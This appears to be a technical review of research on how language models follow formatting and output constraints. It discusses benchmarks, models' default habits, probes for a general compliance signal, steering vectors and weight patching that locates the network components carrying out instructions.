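Suppose that a model would meet a constraint by default in a share *d* of its answers, and that the instruction corrects a share *f* of the rest. Then

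score = d + (1 − d) × f.

If every instruction corrects half of the outputs that would otherwise fail (f = 0.5), a model scores 95% on a constraint it would meet 90% of the time without being told to, and 55% on one it would meet 10% of the time. The 40-point gap comes entirely from the difference in those uninstructed rates.

Compliance can differ widely even between very similar constraints. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B avoided commas in 99.2% of responses when told to, but avoided colons in only 65.8%, because it often writes headings such as "Step 1:". Qwen 2.5 7B avoided colons in 96.7% of responses but semicolons in only 83.3%, compared with Llama's 100%. Habit probably doesn't fully explain these differences, since models normally use commas too. "No commas" is one of IFEval's constraints, so Llama may have been trained more on it.

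In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) introduced *Against-Prior Accuracy*, a score that counts only rules that oppose what models tend to do by default. They gave coding agents rules through system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and user requests. To find the defaults, they ran tasks on nine models with a rule withheld, and labelled the rule if at least five of the nine behaved the same way. All 12 models in the main test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on this measure than on the full set of rules.

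Those figures understate the contrast, because the full set includes the against-prior rules, which account for 52% of the verdicts. Comparing those rules with the other 48% gives an average gap of about 12 points (5.8 / 0.48).

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only 44% of the against-prior verdicts use labels from the nine-model test, and most of the others use labels that people assigned. A GPT-5.2 judge was also involved in 87% of all verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62% of the time. The direction of the gap is more certain, because on rules that programs could check without a judge, all 12 models again did worse when the rules went against their defaults, by 13 points on average.

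Excluding compliance that came from habit hardly changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first, and only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places. Models that follow rules well in general also tend to follow the ones that go against their habits, although the overlap between the two scores guarantees some of this agreement.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests more extreme departures from habit. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, require models to break eight conventions of fine-tuning data, for example by making deliberate typos, writing code without comments, or giving ten pieces of advice without paragraphs or lists. The ranking changed much more here, with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct falling from 5th place on IFEval to 15th.

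The eight types also gave conflicting rankings. On the English questions, Claude 4 Opus scored 90% when it had to give deliberately wrong answers and 30% when it had to correct flawed questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% on the first task and 66% on the second. The second task is a doubtful test of instruction-following, though. In one question, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total for 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct answer is 1520, so a model passes only if it points out that every option is wrong, although nobody asked it to check. A model that picks 1519 is arguably following the request more literally.

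### Failing the task and failing the instruction

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, tried to separate failing to follow an instruction from not knowing the answer. They took multiple-choice questions from existing tests and added instructions that change how the model must give the answer. Because each question has few options, a program can work out many of the possible incorrect outputs in advance.

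Suppose a question asks which device directs traffic between a home network and the internet. The options are A (router) and B (printer), and the model must write the text of the correct option in capitals, without its letter.

| Response | Knowledge error | Instruction error |
|---|---|---|
| ROUTER | No | No |
| router | No | Yes |
| A | No | Yes |
| PRINTER | Yes | No |
| printer | Yes | Yes |

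The two errors can occur together, as in the last row. A response such as "MODEM" matches none of the expected mistakes, so the program leaves it unclassified, as it did with about 20% of errors.

All 19 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, did much worse when they had to transform the answer. GPT-4o chose the right letter 81% of the time without the added instructions, and its score fell by an average of 29 points with them. The smallest Llama model lost 88% of its already low score.

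Instructions lowered performance even when they didn't apply, typically by 5 to 20%. For example, models told to write any numerical answer in words also did worse on questions whose answers weren't numbers. An instruction can therefore cause an error that the program labels a knowledge error, so the labels describe what went wrong in the answer rather than why.

Failures counted as "instruction error" can likewise come from a lack of skill. Some of the instructions ask for the answer spelled backwards, and a model may understand this and still misspell the result. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were almost equal at choosing letters (79% and 81%). On instructions that alter the answer's spelling or case, they scored 37% and 31%. When they had to sort the options and join the last character of each, they scored 36% and 63%. Skill at sorting and copying seems a more natural explanation for the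 36% to 63% gap than willingness to obey.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, a study of small models, comes closer to isolating willingness. It uses only the questions that a model answers correctly under the usual instruction, and counts how often the model repeats the correct answer when told to deviate from it. A failed attempt at the new instruction doesn't count against the model.

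### Why uneven scores don't establish separate abilities

A single ability can produce very uneven scores if some constraints are harder than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which argues that planning involves two abilities, uses this as the hypothesis to beat. It writes the one-ability view as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model with an ability of 1 then succeeds 95% of the time on a constraint of difficulty −2, 50% of the time at difficulty 1, and 12% of the time at difficulty 3. DeepSeek's range from 7% to 100% in MOSAIC is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a second ability.

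The results from coding agents partly fit this view. Huang and colleagues compared pass rates on 242 rules and found an average correlation of 0.62 between pairs of models, so the rules that are hard for one model are largely hard for others too.

But under the formula, a model with more ability has a better chance on every constraint, so Mixtral couldn't be far ahead of Qwen3 on one constraint and far behind it on another. MOSAIC has about 2,000 responses per constraint for each model, too many for luck to explain differences of 40 points. A single ability and constraints of varying difficulty therefore don't fully explain these scores.

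A single instruction-following ability can produce different scores on different constraints, because models have different defaults. Suppose two models respond equally well to instructions, with f = 0.5 again. Without being asked, the first uses dashed lists 80% of the time and keeps to two or three paragraphs 10% of the time, and the second has these rates reversed. The first then scores 90% on lists and 55% on paragraphs, and the second scores 55% and 90%. To distinguish this from two separate abilities, researchers need to measure the defaults as well as the scores, or probe the network's internals for each type of constraint.

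Two abilities may be almost the same even when a statistical model that separates them fits the data better than a model with one. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared both kinds of model on scores from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model with separate abilities for scientific and other subjects fitted better, but the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965.

Tokenisation is another possible source of uneven scores. Because models read tokens rather than letters, constraints on individual letters might be hard for reasons unrelated to instruction-following. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested versions of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on a newspaper puzzle that involves finding words that use only seven given letters, one of which is compulsory. No model used a forbidden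 letter in its final list, but GPT-5-mini found 68% of the valid words and the best Qwen3 model found 23%. Tuck and Verma conclude that tokeniser design doesn't explain why larger Qwen3 models do better than smaller ones, but they can't rule it out as a cause of the differences between model families.

Compliance also depends on how often a type of constraint appears in training. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, reported that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval's familiar constraints, while the leading models of the time scored below 50% on 58 new ones. The new constraints are also harder (one forbids using any word twice), so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training frequency alone.

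In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each model was compared with itself, so its training and tokeniser stayed fixed. Reasoning raised pass rates by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer. It lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that require an exact local form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split is partly circular. But the same pattern then held for the same groups in all four models of Tencent's Hunyuan family, with gains of 11 to 20 points and losses of 5 to 10.

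A fixed difference in difficulty can't make one score rise and the other fall. Answer length could explain part of the loss on exact form, because a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, that loss shrank to about 2 points, while the gain on counting and coordination stayed at about 4. If the remaining loss is real, format compliance depends on more than one process, possibly planning an answer and controlling its exact wording. A model also needs both when it has no constraint to follow.

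## Whether the network holds a general signal of compliance

A general signal of compliance would be a direction in a network's activations that separates answers that follow an instruction from answers that break it, whatever the instruction is. If a network had one, a probe trained to detect broken word limits would also detect invalid JSON. Finding such a signal wouldn't prove that one mechanism produces all compliance, but it would be more direct evidence than benchmark scores because it would come from inside a single network.

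### Prediction carries over to new tasks but not to new instructions

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, paired each of 100 tasks, such as writing a CV, with each of five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. This meant a probe couldn't succeed by learning that a certain instruction always comes with a certain task. They ran the prompts on four chat models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini), recorded which responses complied, and trained linear probes to predict compliance from the activations at the first, middle and last token. The first position matters most because the model has not yet written its answer.

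They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe scores two successes at 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures at 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every success above every failure gets 1.

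At the first token, the probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks they had not seen in training, provided the instruction types were familiar. On unfamiliar instruction types they scored 0.50 to 0.56, at or barely above chance. Heo and colleagues call the direction an "instruction-following dimension", but by this test it covers only the types of instruction used to find it. There were only five types, so a probe could learn from at most four, which gave it little basis for finding what they have in common.

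Even the good scores on new tasks may not require a signal of compliance. Suppose a model follows one type of instruction 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and a test pools equal numbers of both. A probe could identify the type and output its usual success rate. The easy type supplies 75% of the successes, and the hard type supplies 87.5% of the failures. If each success is paired with each failure, the success gets the higher score in 66% of pairs and ties in another 31%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. On a single new type, this probe would give every prompt the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The four models show roughly this pattern, so their probes need to be compared with a predictor that uses only the instruction type.

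Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations could predict, from the prompt alone, which of five ingredients the model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. But the model left out heavy cream in 94% of recipes and garlic in only 19%, so a predictor that knew only each ingredient's omission rate was right 77.4% of the time. The activations added 6.4 points to that, nearly all of it from soy sauce and sugar.

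Heo and colleagues also steered the models along their direction. This raised the success rate more than random changes to the activations did, without making the answers worse, though the gains were small. The comparison suggests that the direction has some effect on compliance and isn't just a label for the type of instruction, but it could have that effect without representing compliance. They found that the direction tracked the phrasing of the prompt more closely than the difficulty of the task or of the instruction. Perhaps some wordings make a model more likely to act on an instruction, and the probe detects those wordings. Detecting them would help someone rewrite a prompt, but it is different from checking internally whether an answer complies.

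A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), examines whether models can estimate how likely they are to have followed an instruction. Using the models' internal states improved these estimates somewhat, but they remained inadequate in more complex cases. The paper also notes a confound in IFEval: incorrect responses tend to be longer than correct ones. A probe at the last token could therefore appear to detect failure when it only detects length.

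### One probe for nine tasks

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested a wider range of instructions on three smaller or newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B). Their nine tasks cover character counts, word counts, JSON, required words, forbidden words, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. They trained separate *specialist* probes for each task, and *general* probes on all nine together, to tell successful responses from failed ones. If the network has one signal of compliance, the general probes should do about as well as the specialists.

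The table gives average accuracy for some of the tasks, with the mean of all nine specialists calculated from the published figures.

| Probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| JSON | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Excluding a word | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Including a word | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Topic | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mean of nine specialists | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
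| General | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara treat the general probe's lower accuracy as evidence against a universal mechanism. In Llama, however, the gap is only about 4 points, and the general probe has a higher average accuracy than the topic and sentiment specialist probes.

The averages probably understate the gap because they combine all layers and three positions in the text, and every probe scores near 0.5 at one of those positions, the tokens before the answer. If the three positions count equally, Llama's specialist probes average about 0.90 at the other two and its general probe averages about 0.83, a gap of about 7 points.

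Even a gap of that size could appear when tasks share a direction. Suppose a network encodes compliance along one direction for both JSON and word limits. JSON failures measure 1 along it and successes 3, while word-limit failures measure 4 and successes 6. Specialist probes with thresholds at 2 and 5 make no mistakes, but a general probe with a single threshold gets at most 75% right. A real general probe can also use other directions that distinguish the tasks, so it would probably lose less accuracy than this.

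A general probe can also do well without any shared signal. If compliance with JSON showed up only in the first number of the residual stream and compliance with word limits only in the second, a probe could add the two numbers and predict both. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, more than enough for nine separate signals. The general probe's accuracy of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have anything in common.

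Testing a specialist probe on a task it wasn't trained on avoids this problem, because the probe can't combine signals that were absent from its training. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that most transfer was weak and that it clustered in groups of tasks. Some was strong, though, with Llama's topic probe reaching 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on excluding a word. Topic and sentiment both depend on meaning, but it's less obvious what either shares with excluding a word.

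Weak transfer is also harder to interpret here than in Heo and colleagues' test. The measure here is accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so a probe that ranks every response on the new task correctly can still score 50% if all its values fall on one side of the threshold. Heo and colleagues used AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold can't explain their scores of 0.50 to 0.56 on new instruction types.

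Accuracy can also mislead when two tasks use the same information with opposite labels. For example, the word "house" in a sentence means success if the prompt asks for the word and failure if the prompt forbids it. A probe that predicts success on one task by detecting the word would be wrong almost every time if applied unchanged to the other.

The responses also came from different kinds of text in each task: news articles for topic, film and product reviews for sentiment, and online comments for toxicity. If a probe trained on news fails on reviews, either the new instruction or the new kind of text could be responsible. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate the two afterwards. Its probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but each kind came from its own dataset.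 Because the dataset and the kind of reasoning coincided exactly, removing the information about the dataset necessarily reduced accuracy to chance. Heo and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every instruction type with the same tasks.

### Removing one task's information from another

Rocchetti and Ferrara's ablation test asks whether the probe for one task depends on information that another task's probes use. Suppose the aim is to remove the information about sentiment. They train a linear probe on sentiment, remove its direction from the activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until accuracy falls below 0.55. The directions they have removed by then form the *row space*, and the remaining ones form the *null space*. They then give the topic probe activations that contain only the null space and calculate

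normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

If the topic probe's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the normalised drop is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A drop of 1 would mean it had lost all of that advantage, and a drop near 0 would mean it didn't rely on the information about sentiment.

Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and where it did appear, it often ran in only one direction. In Llama, the topic probe relied on information from the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes relied on information from several other tasks. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialist probes in any of the three models. This is better evidence of separation than the gap in accuracy, because if the specialist probes all relied on one strong common signal,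 the general probe should have found it, and removing it should have damaged them all.

Rocchetti and Ferrara describe these dependencies as causal, but the ablation changes only the probe's input. They did not have the models write answers with the directions removed, so the results show overlap in the information available to probes, but not whether the models' compliance depends on that information.

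The one-way dependencies are also hard to interpret without knowing how many directions each removal took out, since removing 50 directions will usually do more damage than removing five. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control. Sahoo and colleagues used a similar control for steering. Pushing along the direction between two kinds of reasoning gave 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, compared with 31.7% for random pushes of the same size, and the difference was not statistically significant.

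Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the directions respond specifically to constraints by measuring how strongly they appeared in open-ended text, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful", with no instruction and no chat template. In Llama the signal was close to zero for seven of the nine tasks. In Qwen it was often stronger than in text written to a constraint, which suggests that the probes had picked up general features of language. Llama also had the best general probe, and Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a more abstract signal is easier to separate from ordinary language. However, this pattern comes from three models that also differ in size and family. Some of Llama's low readings could also come from the missing chat template rather than the missing instruction.

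### Whether the signal appears before the answer

Heo and colleagues could predict compliance before the answer began, but Rocchetti and Ferrara report that they could not. Their probes stayed near 50% accuracy on the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Accuracy rose sharply once the answer started, held at about 85 to 95%, and peaked at the token that ends the turn. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than planning it in advance, and that the final peak may be a last check.

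But the probed models did not write those answers. According to the paper's appendix, Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of responses from four language models and existing collections of text, and ran each one through the probed model with a prompt. To create failures, they paired prompts with responses that were correct for a different version of the task. For instance, they used a good 20-word sentence as a failed answer to a request for five words. They made half the examples successes and half failures.

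The probes' chance accuracy before the answer follows from this design. The models process text from left to right, so activations before the answer depend only on the prompt. Suppose the same request for five words appears twice, once with a five-word sentence attached and once with a 20-word sentence. The activations before the answer are identical, but one example counts as a success and the other as a failure, so no probe can get both right. Even if the model had already planned a perfect five-word answer, the probe would still be at chance, because it has to predict which sentence the researchers attached. The finding is therefore not evidence against planning, and it doesn't contradict Heo and colleagues, whose probes predicted whether the model's own answers would succeed.

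The high accuracy during the answer also has a simpler explanation than monitoring, which is that the activations contain information about whether a text matches the request, and a model could get this from reading the text. The probes detected failures of character count, word count, JSON and word exclusion with over 90% accuracy in the first few layers, but detected failures of topic, sentiment and formality best in later layers. This is roughly the pattern to expect if they read surface features early in the network and meaning later on. The specialists were also consistently better at detecting failures to exclude a word than failures to include one (0.82 against 0.75 in Llama), even though both depend on whether the word is present. Some of their accuracy may therefore come from other differences between the texts.

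A model's ability to read a text could still be connected to its ability to control its own writing. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to meet length limits, and also to count the words in their own earlier outputs. The combination beat the next-best training method by an average of 4.6 points on length benchmarks. Learning to recognise length seems to have helped the models control it, which is evidence that training can connect the two skills, but not that they are connected in models without this training.

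Studies in which the models wrote their own answers do find information about an answer before it is written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The probes used the models' activations on the prompt to predict, better than chance, how long a response would be, how many steps a solution would take, and which animal would appear in a story. When they applied the animal probe at later points in the story, its accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the point where the animal appeared. The accuracy of the probe for whether an answer would be correct changed in a similar way.

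In this experiment, the model always picked its most probable next token, so the prompt determined the entire answer. A sufficiently complex calculation on the prompt's activations could therefore recover any property of the answer. The experiment shows that a simple probe can recover such information, but this doesn't establish that the model planned its answer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as a plan for a later word only if the feature both encodes that word and influences the words leading up to it. A probe that predicts a response's length from the subject of the question would not meet that standard.

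A signal present before the model answers may reflect competence rather than compliance. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before it answered to predict whether it would solve mathematics and coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on mathematics, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the question. The probe predicted correctness, but its AUROC is within the range Heo and colleagues found for compliance. Prompts that are difficult for a model could lower both its correctness and compliance scores.

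Linear probes don't always beat simple baselines, either. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, question length alone predicted success better (0.73) than the linear probe did (0.68). And when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer before answering, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. If the same is true of compliance, a probe at the start of a response will predict it less well in models that reason at length than in the chat models Heo and colleagues tested.

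For a cleaner test of timing, researchers could have each model answer each prompt several times. They could then check, for one type of instruction at a time, whether a probe can distinguish the prompts the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. The probe could not rely on differences in difficulty between types, and the labels would reflect the model's own behavior. Researchers would still have to separate prompts where the model ignores the instruction from prompts where it tries to follow it but lacks the skill.

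### What a failed general probe can rule out

If a general probe fails where specialized probes succeed, the tested instructions don't share one easily readable signal of success at the layers and positions examined. Heo and colleagues' result on new instruction types is the stronger evidence, because their labels came from the models' own answers and their measure didn't depend on a threshold. Both studies provide evidence against a shared signal for output constraints in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Neither tests refusal, conflicts between system and user, or long tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara's toxicity task doesn't test refusal because a toxic comment counts as success when the instruction requests one.

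The failure of a general probe doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, such as an early stage that processes every type of instruction. If the model's errors all arise in later, separate stages, the early stage works the same way in successful and failed answers, so a probe trained to tell those answers apart can't detect it.

A shared mechanism could also affect behaviour in a way that a linear probe doesn't detect. *Patches of Nonlinearity* found that instruction representations are linearly separable but affect later processing nonlinearly. They seem to select which pathway the later layers use. Two instructions could pass through the same selector but lead to different pathways, and probes trained on the results would find little in common. Rocchetti and Ferrara also tried nonlinear probes, and their general probes still performed worse than the specialist ones. However, those probes were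 also used to detect success rather than a selector.

Even if a general probe succeeded, the model might not act on the information the probe detects. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), probes could tell whether a constraint was in force with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, yet models often failed to act on the constraint. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for errors on medical questions, where steering along directions that a probe needed for classification did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

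## Which parts of the network carry out an instruction

Finding which parts of a network produce an answer that follows an instruction requires interventions as well as probes. If a model relied on the same few components to produce valid JSON, stay within a word limit and write in capital letters, altering those components would affect all three.

### A separate vector for each constraint

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, steered four small chat models (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B) towards individual constraints, such as answering in JSON. To make the steering vector for JSON, they ran many requests both with and without a sentence asking for JSON. For each request, they took the residual stream activation at the last token of the prompt with the instruction and subtracted the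 same activation from the plain prompt. Averaging these differences largely cancelled out the subjects of the requests and left the effect of the instruction.

They then added this vector at one layer while the model answered new requests. For format constraints, they scaled it so that the activations reached the level typical of prompts with the instruction. In the earlier two-number example, an ordinary request measured 1.4 along the JSON direction and a request for JSON measured 6.4, so the adjustment would be 5. If the activations already measured 6.4, the adjustment would be zero.

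When the prompt didn't mention the format constraint, adding steering vectors raised accuracy from about 10% to about 30%. The initial 10% came from outputs that happened to meet the constraint, such as a sentence without commas. A written instruction alone gave 60% to 90%, so the vectors reproduced only part of its effect. Combining the vectors with the written instruction clearly helped two of the four models.

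Averaging loses any detail that differs between prompts. One IFEval constraint requires a specific closing sentence, and an average over many such sentences doesn't specify which one to write. For keywords, Stolfo and colleagues therefore computed a separate vector for each word. The vectors for instructions to avoid a word made the models more likely to use it. Subtracting the vector for *including* the word worked much better. The vectors therefore seem to represent the word itself more than obedience to an instruction about it.

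Stolfo and colleagues improved Phi-3's adherence to both format and length constraints by adding a separate vector for each. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best, because earlier attempts by others to merge several vectors into one had largely failed. Their result shows that the two signals can coexist, but not that the same components handle both signals.

Vectors computed from chat models also worked in the corresponding base models. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's vectors steered the base model better than the base model's own vectors did. The base model must therefore already have some ability to turn the signal in these vectors into formatted text, even if it doesn't produce a strong signal itself. Stolfo and colleagues tested this transfer only between versions of the same model, which share an architecture and most of their training.

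### Copying one component's weights

A vector can show that a signal controls behaviour, but not which components produce that signal. The candidates are attention heads and neurons. An *attention head* copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. A *neuron* responds to a pattern at a single position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response, to the residual stream. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and about 229,000 neurons.

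*Weight Patching* searches for the components that instruction tuning changed in order to produce the signal. It starts with a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which have the same architecture but different weights. The researchers computed a vector for each constraint by Stolfo and colleagues' method and chose the layer where adding it to the base model best restored compliance. They then gave both models the same prompt and measured how closely the activations at that layer matched the vector. Finally, they copied the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, ran the prompt again and calculated

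restoration = (match after copying − match in base model) / (match in tuned model − match in base model),

averaged over many prompts.

Suppose the match is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned model, and copying one neuron's weights from the tuned model into the base model raises the base model's match to 0.30. The restoration is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, which means copying the neuron's weights closes a fifth of the gap between the two models.

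The more common method, *activation patching*, copies a component's output instead of its weights. The two methods can give very different results for a head that only passes information on. Copying such a head's output from the tuned model includes the information it received from earlier components, and might raise the match to 0.50, a restoration of 0.6. Copying only its weights leaves it with the weak input from the base model, so the match might reach only 0.22, a restoration of 0.04. A high score under activation patching therefore shows that the signal passes through a component, while a high score under weight patching is evidence that training stored part of the signal in that component's own weights.

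The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only some of a head's. In many models, several heads share the weights that determine what information they can read, so copying those would alter more than one head. Copying only some of a head's weights could make heads look less important as sources than they are.

The method is also slow. Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 days for Llama 2 13B, so the researchers usually picked out neurons with an estimate that takes seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the full test and the estimate overlapped by 80% in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one. It is therefore less certain exactly which neurons are important in larger models.

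### The same stages with partly different components

In the main experiments, the model had to write its whole answer in capital letters. The results suggest that it does this in three stages. Neurons in the early layers produce the first parts of the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into words in capitals.

The researchers tested these roles by removing groups of components from the tuned model and restoring them in the base model. Removing a few middle-layer heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, as one would expect if they relay a signal from elsewhere. Removing the early neurons reduced compliance more, and restoring them recovered much more. The later neurons were also important in both tests. The important heads also attended more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads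 in the base model.

Part of this order follows from the method, because the researchers classified components as upstream or downstream by whether they came before or after the layer where they measured the signal. But the method didn't require the strongest sources to be neurons in the earliest layers, or heads and neurons to react so differently to removal and restoration.

As a further check, the researchers traced which neurons fed the 20 most important heads and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found. In the 3B model, the overlap averaged 35%, or 54% counting only each constraint's best-matching head. Capital letters, the constraint that illustrates the three stages, had the highest overlap of the six constraints tested in this model, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, so this evidence is weaker for the other five.

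The other five constraints were avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, wrapping it in quotation marks, and highlighting a number of sections. Across all six, neurons again acted mainly as sources and producers of the output, and heads mainly as relays. But the most important individual heads and neurons had limited overlap between constraints. When the researchers restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one constraint in the base model, compliance usually recovered most on that constraint and somewhat on others. *Weight Patching* concludes that the constraints share "a common mechanistic template", but that the components carrying it out are partly task-specific.

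The researchers left out the other 19 of IFEval's 25 constraints, including JSON and word counts, because their vectors were too weak for reliable analysis. This selection may make the six more alike inside the network than output constraints in general, since each can be controlled well with a single direction. A weak vector could mean that a constraint uses a different mechanism, or that averaging removed something essential, as with the closing sentences.

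Comparing base and tuned models also misses whatever they have in common. If a component that processes every instruction formed during pretraining and fine-tuning left it unchanged, copying its weights between the models would have no effect, so its restoration score would be zero even if every constraint depended on it. Limited overlap among the high-scoring components therefore shows that fine-tuning changed partly different components for different constraints, but a shared component from pretraining could still exist.

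Some evidence suggests that the scores are useful beyond individual constraints. One experiment merged a Llama 2 13B model tuned for instructions with one tuned for code, using the scores to decide how much each contributed to every component. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a simple average of the two sets of weights. But that average also beat the instruction-tuned model's 35.5, so some of the improvement came from merging itself, not from preserving the components that already handled instructions.

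### Shared early processing in simple tasks

*Patches of Nonlinearity* examines whether eight simple tasks, such as giving an adjective's antonym or stating an animal's usual colour, share parts of the network. The researchers first tested whether a model stores the instruction before it processes the question. They copied the activations at the instruction's last token into a prompt that contained the question but no instruction. This made the correct answer more likely in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so a compact representation of the task forms before the model processes the question.

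Copying activations at two layers together often did more than the sum of copying each alone. Scores based on the right answer's rank can exaggerate this effect. For example, if the score is 1 divided by the rank and copying either layer alone moves the answer from 20th to 10th place, the score rises by 0.05, but if copying both moves it to first place, the score rises by 0.95. The effect also appeared in the model's raw scores for the answer, so ranking probably doesn't explain all of it. Methods that test one component at a time can underrate components that work only in combination. This applies to weight patching too, where removing early neurons had little effect until enough of them were gone, and then compliance fell sharply.

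To see whether tasks share components, the researchers traced the strongest attention paths from the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. For three of the tasks, nearly the same heads were active in the first two layers, but different heads in later layers. They conclude that a common early process builds a representation of the task, and that this representation then determines which task-specific path the model uses.

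Similar wording could explain some of the similarity in the early layers. The three instructions all begin with "Given an adjective" or "Given an animal", continue with "state its", and end with a full stop. The researchers compared the heads at that last token. Early layers tend to process surface features, so sentences this similar might activate the same heads there whatever the task. A better test of a shared process for reading instructions would compare differently worded instructions with ordinary sentences that have the same structure and punctuation.

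The instruction for the fourth task in this comparison has two sentences, a question about whether an animal can fly and a direction to print "yes" or "no". The strongest paths came mostly from the end of the first sentence, where the active heads resembled those for the animal-colour task. The active heads at the end of the second sentence were markedly different. Because the second sentence is an output constraint, the model may process what to answer and how to present it partly separately. One instruction in a very small model is weak evidence for this, and a better test would combine many tasks with many output formats.

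Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, compared broader types of request. They gave Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen models 1,200 instructions for classification, coding, question answering, writing, mathematics and summarisation. For each instruction, they picked out the neurons active on the largest share of its tokens. They measured the similarity between two sets of neurons by dividing the number in both by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 neurons with 75 in common would score 75 / 125 = 0.6.

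Instructions of the same type generally activated more similar neurons than instructions of different types. The number of selected neurons in each layer followed a similar pattern for all six types. In the Llama and Mistral models, the number was high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again near the output. Zhang and colleagues say this probably reflects a shared mechanism for processing instructions.

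This resembles the order in weight patching, with neurons most important early and late, but the evidence is much weaker. A neuron qualified if it was often active on the instruction's tokens, even if it was just as active on any other text. The pattern across layers could therefore reflect how often neurons at different depths are active in general. Classification and summarisation had especially similar neurons, but half the instructions for each came from the same public collection, so a similar writing style could explain this. Zhang and colleagues also compared types of task rather than output constraints, and they didn't test whether removing the selected neurons would stop the model from following instructions.

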